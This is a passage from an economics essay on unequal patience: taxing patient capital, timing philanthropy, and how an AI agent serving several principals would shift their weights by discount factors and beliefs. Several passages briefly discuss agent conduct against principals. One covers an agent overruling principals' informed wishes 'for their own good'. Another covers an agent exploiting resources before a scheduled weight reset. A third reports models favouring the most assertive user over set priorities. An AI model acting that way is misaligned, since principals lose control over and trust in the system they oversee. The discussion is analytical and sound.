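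The spender can keep consuming even after the saver owns all the capital. Suppose the tax takes 40 per cent of all spending and the saver and the spender each receive half of the revenue. The spender can then still consume 20 per cent of the total. This floor holds only if the spender can't borrow against future payments, for the same reason that impatient workers in earlier models did better when they couldn't pledge their wages. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) mentions a ban on such borrowing as a possible part of a universal basic income.

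Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership as well as consumption, because they fear that concentrated capital leads to concentrated power. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, a state investment fund gives more, and personal shareholdings give even more. Impatient citizens would tend to sell their shares to patient ones, so a government that wanted to keep ownership widespread would probably have to restrict sales.

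Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit. An owner this patient would also spend little, so it would be very hard to tax through either profits or consumption.

### Patient philanthropy

Someone might also accumulate wealth to give it away. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) considers how a donor should time gifts to a cause that less patient donors also support. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) treats the problem as a game. In the simplest versions of the game, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later.

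For example, suppose impatient donors hold 99 per cent of the money for a cause and a patient foundation holds the other 1 per cent. All of them earn 5 per cent a year, and the good done each year is the logarithm of total spending. The impatient donors discount at 8 per cent and spend 8 per cent of their money each year, so their spending falls by 3 per cent a year. If the foundation waits a year, its money grows by 5 per cent and each unit of money does about 3 per cent more good. After discounting at 1 per cent, the foundation gains about 7 per cent a year by waiting.

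The foundation's best plan is to invest everything until it is ρ_I/ρ_P − 1 times as rich as the impatient donors. Here that multiple is 7, which takes about 82 years to reach. The calculation assumes the impatient donors ignore the foundation. If they foresee its plan, they can spend their own money even sooner and leave the later years to the foundation. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. The patient donor still benefits, and the payoff from acting patiently, compared with spending at a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as the donor's initial share of the money tends to zero.

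*Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate* names existential catastrophe, expropriation and value drift, in which later trustees stop pursuing the founder's aims, as risks to money held for a long time. A constant yearly risk of losing the money has the same effect as raising the discount rate. If the foundation alone faces a 2 per cent risk, its effective discount rate is 3 per cent and it should start spending after about 64 years. By then there is a 72 per cent chance that it has already lost everything. At a risk of nearly 7 per cent, it should start spending immediately.

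Founders can try to reduce these risks. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, a charity's plan, discusses a separate legal entity with a fixed moral objective, worded broadly enough to allow for new moral insights. But broad wording also makes it easier for later trustees to drift from the founders' intentions.

Payout rules are a more immediate obstacle. A requirement to spend 5 per cent a year would stop the foundation in the example from growing, since it earns only 5 per cent. In a fully automated economy with much higher returns, the same rule would hardly slow it down.

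Some critics ask why a foundation should invest the money when the recipients could invest it themselves. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a hypothetical gift of $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7 per cent and collectively own $8.68 trillion a century later. Recipients with ordinary discount rates would spend much of the money long before then, so the foundation's plan produces a different result only by overriding their preferences. Whether it should do so is a moral question that the models don't settle. Patience is easiest to defend when the later beneficiaries are not yet born, since today's recipients may value them less than the foundation does.

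Later beneficiaries may also need the money less. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to* raises the possibility that everyone will be so rich that a gift does little good. If recipients have logarithmic utility and their consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, waiting does more good than giving now only when the foundation earns more than 10 per cent plus its own discount rate. In an economy run by machines, the case for waiting would therefore be strongest if recipients owned no capital and received little through redistribution, because their consumption would not keep up with the foundation's returns.

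## An AI agent serving principals of unequal patience

Principals who have agreed on a long-run plan still need someone to carry it out. This could be a board of trustees, or an AI agent that manages an endowment for two families or a security system for several countries. Such an agent would face many decisions that nobody had foreseen, so it would need a rule for weighing its principals' interests in each one.

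### Weights the agent carries forward

At date t, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises the sum of λ_i β_i^t V_i(t) over all principals, where V_i(t) is the utility principal i will receive from then on, discounted back to date t. An agent can follow this plan by storing one number for each principal. The number starts at the welfare weight λ_i, and after every step the agent multiplies it by that principal's discount factor:

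w_i(t+1) = β_i w_i(t).

For example, suppose an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of work gives 0.3 units of utility to a patient principal with a daily discount factor of 0.9. A day of play gives 0.5 units to an impatient principal with a factor of 0.5. Both principals' weights start at 1, so on the first day play is worth 0.5 to the agent and work 0.3. On the second day the impatient principal's weight is 0.5 and the patient principal's is 0.9, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27. Play's value keeps halving each day while work's falls by only 10%, so the agent plays on the first day and works every day after that.

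| Behaviour | Weighted total at the start |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

An agent that went back to the original weights every morning would also plan to play today and work from tomorrow on. But it would make the same plan the next day, so it would play forever, which is the worst outcome in the table. The agent has the same options every day, so a fixed rule that looks only at today's options can't produce the best plan either. The agent has to remember the date or the current weights.

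According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, an agent that uses the weighted average of its principals' discount factors would be consistent over time but could act against a wish that they all share. Suppose the impatient principal has a discount factor of 0.5 and 40 per cent of the weight, and the patient one has a factor of 0.9 and 60 per cent of the weight, so the average factor is 0.74. A project would give each of them 48 units of utility today, take 140 from each tomorrow and give each 100 the day after. Both principals would gain 3 units, but the agent calculates a loss of about 0.8 and turns the project down. It would accept if it applied each principal's own discount factor first and then took the weighted average of the results.

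### Weights that move with predictions

Principals may also disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what a Pareto-optimal agent must do in that case, and Critch and Russell illustrate the result with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it in half between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and none from no cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

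No robot with fixed weights can carry out this policy. It would give Bob the whole cake if Alice had less than a third of the weight, split it if she had between one and two-thirds, and give it all to her if she had more, whatever its colour. (At exactly a third or two-thirds the robot is indifferent between two of the options and could let the colour decide, but one of the two people could then expect no more than 20.)

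Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

Σ_i λ_i P_i(observations so far) E_i[U_i].

Here P_i is the probability that principal i gave in advance to what the agent has observed, given the actions it took. E_i[U_i] is the principal's expected utility under that principal's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has nine-tenths of the total weight and gets the whole cake.

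The proof replaces the two principals with a single imaginary decision problem. A hidden coin toss, with odds equal to the starting weights, determines both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility counts. An agent that maximises expected utility in this problem also maximises the weighted sum for the real principals. As the agent makes observations, it updates the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule. Although the coin is only a mathematical device, Critch suggests that for a person who reasoned this way, the resulting change in priorities might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

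Desai, Critch and Russell tested such an agent in a simulated grid with two goals, one for each principal (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). The first principal believed that every move would succeed. The second believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing and taking the agent to a different neighbouring square. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent at first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which raised the first principal's relative weight about sixfold (1/0.8^8), it turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, so the first principal's weight fell to zero and no later observation could have restored it.

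The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch calls this assumption critical, because negotiators normally learn from each other's views. If they come to hold the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

### One rule for patience and beliefs

None of these three papers includes discount factors, but adding them takes only one step. Critch and Russell allow each principal's utility to depend on the whole history in any way, so it can be a discounted sum. At date t, the part of this sum that the agent can still influence equals β_i^t times the utility from then on, so principal i's weight becomes

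w_i(t) = λ_i β_i^t P_i(observations up to t).

At each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by their discount factor and by the probability they assigned to the latest observation. If observations are independent and the principals never change their beliefs, the logarithm of the ratio of two principals' weights grows on average by the difference between their survival indices, where principal i's index is log β_i − D_i. The same indices determine which traders can survive in complete markets.

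An agent may make far more observations than a market has events to bet on, and every observation moves the weights, even an irrelevant one such as the colour of the cake. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent yes-or-no observations a day, each as unpredictable as a fair coin. A principal who always puts the chance of "yes" at 50.02 per cent then loses weight to an accurate rival as fast as a principal with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 loses it to one with a factor of 0.99. Real principals would correct such an error as evidence came in, or would have no opinion about most of what the agent sees. Even so, an optimal agent that settled every disagreement in this way might hand control to the better forecaster long before patience made any difference.

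### When the agent knows more than its principals

The cake policy appeals to Alice and Bob because each expects to win the bet. An agent that knew the true probability p of a red cake would calculate Alice's expected utility as 30p and Bob's as 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. An equal split gives them a total of 40. If p is one half, each gets an average of only 15 from the policy that both preferred to a certain 20.

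Bets between principals are therefore wasteful when the agent knows more than they do. The agent could use its own forecasts for all of them, so that only their discount factors would change the weights. The plan would then not meet the theorem's definition of Pareto optimality, which is based on each principal's own beliefs. But there is little reason to use that definition when both principals would drop the bet if they knew what the agent knows.

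The agent can often resolve the conflict by sharing its forecasts with the principals. If they trust those forecasts, they will agree and no longer have a reason to bet. Critch discusses a related case in which Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, and suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in return for it. The conflict is harder to resolve when the principals have heard everything but still disagree and want the bet. An agent that refuses is then overruling them for their own good, which rival companies or states are unlikely to accept from a system they own jointly.

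This objection doesn't apply to shifts in influence that come from differences in patience. An impatient principal who trades late influence for early influence is acting on a preference, not a forecast, so nothing the agent knows about the world would show that the trade is a mistake.

### How long agents run and whom they serve

The next table shows how patience alone changes the weights when they start equal and the yearly discount factors are 0.99 and 0.95.

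| Time | Growth in the ratio of patient to impatient weight | Patient principal's share of the weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 50.003 |
| 11 days | 0.12% | 50.03 |
| 4 weeks | 0.3% | 50.1 |
| 1 year | 4.2% | 51.0 |
| 30 years | 3.4-fold | 77.5 |
| 100 years | 62-fold | 98.4 |

AI agents' tasks today fall in the top three rows or above them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the median work step in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of steps lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months before. Some projects take much longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes just under four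 weeks of work on more than 30 biology models. Over such periods, hardly anyone would notice if an agent ignored differences in patience.

More capable agents do not necessarily take longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the same theorem took 30 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof. Discounting depends on elapsed time, not the amount of work, so a job that a large team finishes in a day shifts the weights by only one day's discounting.

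Urgency is also easy to confuse with impatience. If two teams share an agent and one has a deadline on Friday, the agent should probably serve that team first, because it has more at stake this week. The agent need not give that team's interests less weight afterwards.

Another reason most current agents don't face the problem is that they serve a single principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers usually train language models to satisfy one user, even though organisations increasingly use them in teams. Many agents that deal with several parties still work for only one of them. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that stay loyal to the person who instructed them while, for example, negotiating with a vendor.

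Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, a chief executive tells the agent to halt the development of a new model and an engineer tells it to continue. The agent is supposed to follow priorities the researchers fixed in advance, but even leading models frequently failed to follow them consistently when users' aims conflicted. The researchers warn that a model may instead favour whoever words a request most assertively. At present, accidental changes in priority are a much bigger problem than the small deliberate ones that unequal patience requires. It would probably be safer for ordinary software to calculate the weights from the date and pass them to the model, since the principals could then check them.

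Patience starts to matter when an agent has a job that lasts for decades, such as managing an endowment or carrying out a treaty. No single model would stay in use that long, so each new model would have to start with its predecessor's current weights on the principals' interests. If the operators reset each model to the original weights, the agent would behave like the one that plans every morning to start work tomorrow. Critch and Russell have cases of this scale in mind, including two nations that share a powerful AI system to avoid an arms race.

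### Claiming to be more patient

An agent can't observe its principals' discount factors directly, and principals may be tempted to misstate them. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem and mentions two other temptations, to exaggerate one's alternatives to a deal and to distort one's reported beliefs.

If the agent divides a resource using fixed welfare weights, a principal always gains by claiming to be more patient. A principal that reports a discount factor of b has a weight of λb^t in year t. A higher b leaves the first year's weight unchanged and raises the weight in every later year. In the fund with equal welfare weights and logarithmic utility, an impatient principal that honestly reports 0.95 gets a plan worth the same to it as a constant 29.7 units a year. If it claims 0.99, it gets half of every payment, which is worth 50. The patient principal can respond by claiming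 0.999, and the contest ends only when both reports are as close to 1 as the agent allows. The plan then splits every payment equally, which eliminates the gains from trading across time.

Giving each principal an equal budget removes most of the temptation to misreport patience. The agent uses each budget to buy claims on payments in different years at market prices, choosing the best bundle for the discount factor that principal reported. A principal too small to affect prices can't gain by lying, because an honest report already gets it the best bundle it can afford.

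Under logarithmic utility, an equal budget amounts to a welfare weight of 1 − b, so the principal's weight in year t is (1 − b)b^t. These weights add up to one over all years, whatever b is, and a claim to be more patient therefore costs weight in the early years. When prices are given, the part of the principal's total utility that depends on its report is

Σ β^t log[(1 − b)b^t] = [log(1 − b) + (β/(1 − β)) log b] / (1 − β).

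This is largest at b = β, the true discount factor. Reports about beliefs work the same way, because probabilities must add up to one. If a small principal with logarithmic utility overstated the chance of red, it would expect to lose more from green than it gained from red.

Large principals can still gain a little by influencing prices. If the fund's two principals have equal budgets and both are honest, the plan is worth 64.9 units a year to the impatient one and 59.9 to the patient one. If the impatient principal claimed a discount factor of 0.96, it would appear less eager for early payments and would get them at lower prices. Its plan would then be worth about 66.3 units, and the other's would fall to about 57.7. But a claim of 0.99 would reduce the value of its plan to 50. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore limited even with two principals, whereas under fixed welfare weights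 it has no limit.

Budgets only work for things that an agent can divide. For a single shared decision, such as how fast to use up a common fishery, *Social discount rate* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2020) offers another approach. It replaces the usual Pareto condition with one called consensus Pareto. Together with equal treatment of individuals and continuity, this condition leads society to choose its discount rate by a generalised form of median voting. Suppose three villagers report discount rates of 1, 3 and 5 per cent, and the agent uses the middle one. The rate stays at 3 per cent even if the most patient villager claims zero or the least patient claims 10. A fixed median rate also stops influence from shifting to the most patient villager over time, although the villagers then miss some plans that all of them would prefer.

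### Limiting the shift

The founders of a joint agent could decide that no principal should ever lose nearly all its influence. A simple way is to reset the weights to their starting values every N years. Historical discounting, a smoother method, pulls the weights back a little every year:

w_i(t+1) = η (β_i/β) w_i(t) + (1 − η) w_i(0).

The agent discounts all later years with a single collective factor β, and the ratio β_i/β adjusts for the difference between principal i's patience and β. The number η, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the past shift in weights the agent keeps. At η = 1 the rule gives the original plan, and at η = 0 the weights stay constant.

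To find where a weight settles, set w_i(t+1) equal to w_i(t), which gives

w_i = w_i(0) (1 − η) / (1 − η β_i/β).

With a collective factor of 0.99, the patient principal's weight stays at its starting value. If η = 0.98, the impatient principal's weight falls to 0.02/(1 − 0.98 × 0.95/0.99), or about 0.34 of its starting value. If the two start with equal weights, the impatient principal keeps 0.34/1.34, or about 25 per cent, of the total weight for ever. With logarithmic utility, its share of the weight is also its share of the fund. The next table gives this share as a percentage under several rules.

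| Rule | Year 30 | Year 100 | Very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan (η = 1) | 22.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| η = 0.99 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| η = 0.98 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| η = 0.95 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Reset every 30 years | 50.0 | 39.8 | Falls from 50 to 23, then resets |

The lasting share depends on the collective discount factor, β, as well as on η. In the original plan β makes no difference, because it cancels out of the ratio of the weights. With historical discounting, a low β can remove the impatient principal's protection entirely. If β were 0.96 and η still 0.98, the patient principal's weight would be multiplied each year by 0.98 × 0.99/0.96, or about 1.01. It would grow without limit, and the impatient principal's share would again tend to zero. Founders who want to guarantee a minimum share must therefore keep β above η times the highest discount factor.

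Both methods make the agent inconsistent over time, which can cause trouble if it can store resources. Just before a reset, the patient principal has 77 per cent of the weight. An agent that maximised its current weighted sum would then have a reason to use up stored goods for that principal before the weights changed. The agent would need a separate rule against working around the reset.

### Who agreed to the plan

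The case for leaving the original plan alone is that the principals agreed to it, and the patient one gave up early payments in exchange for its later share. Restoring the impatient principal's weight later would let it trade away its late payments and then take them back. Heal and Millner add in *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013) that such collective plans are renegotiation-proof, though not time consistent. The impatient principal may come to want a new plan, but any change that helped it would hurt the patient one. Heal and Millner consider this stability an advantage for public decisions.

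A limit that both sides foresee also changes what they will agree to at the start. If the equal-wealth plan reset its weights every 30 years, the patient principal would receive less than half of every payment. It would do better to keep its own half of the fund, so the impatient principal would have to give up most of its early advantage to get an agreement.

Limits are also an inefficient way to help the impatient principal, as judged on the first day. Starting from equal weights, historical discounting with η = 0.98 raises the plan's value to the impatient principal from 29.7 to about 37.6 constant units a year, and lowers its value to the patient principal from 85.2 to about 70.2. If the founders instead kept the unrestricted plan and started the patient principal with 0.68 times the other's weight, the impatient principal would still get 37.6 units, but the patient one would get about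 80.4. The limit therefore wastes the equivalent of about 10 units a year, a tenth of the fund.

The case for a limit depends on the people who come later. If the impatient principal is a state or a family, its later members never agreed to the plan. Pointing out that the impatient side was compensated is a good answer to one person who regrets a bargain, but a weaker one to that person's great-grandchildren.

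The calculation of waste uses the founders' preferences, which give very little weight to year 100. The result also changes if each year's members of the impatient group count as separate principals. Nobody can store the good, so any plan that hands out all 100 units every year is then Pareto-optimal, because giving the patient principal more would leave some year's members with less. The plan with a lasting 25 per cent share is no longer wasteful, but neither is the original plan, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer either.

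It would be clearer to settle this when setting up the agent than to correct the weights later. If the founders think their successors have claims of their own, they can list them as principals from the start and give them weights that the founders' impatience doesn't reduce. The agent can then follow a single consistent plan without resetting the weights. A principal who represents only themselves needs no such protection and can trade away as much late influence as they like. However, later members can't take part in the negotiation, so someone else must choose their weights. The founders have a conflict of interest in doing this, because they can't trade the influence they reserve for their successors for early consumption.

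Principals may also keep some control over the agent, such as the ability to retrain it or switch it off. An agreement that gives one side very little from now on may then not last, as with traders who can default. Desai and colleagues raised the same concern about their grid experiment, in which the losing principal's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent turned towards the other goal. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals keep control to future work, but they say the benefits of such an agreement depend on the principals' willingness to uphold it after the agent has settled their bets. If the impatient principal can end the arrangement, the patient one may prefer to leave it a lasting share. The share only has to be large enough to make staying worthwhile, which may be more or less than a fixed η would give.
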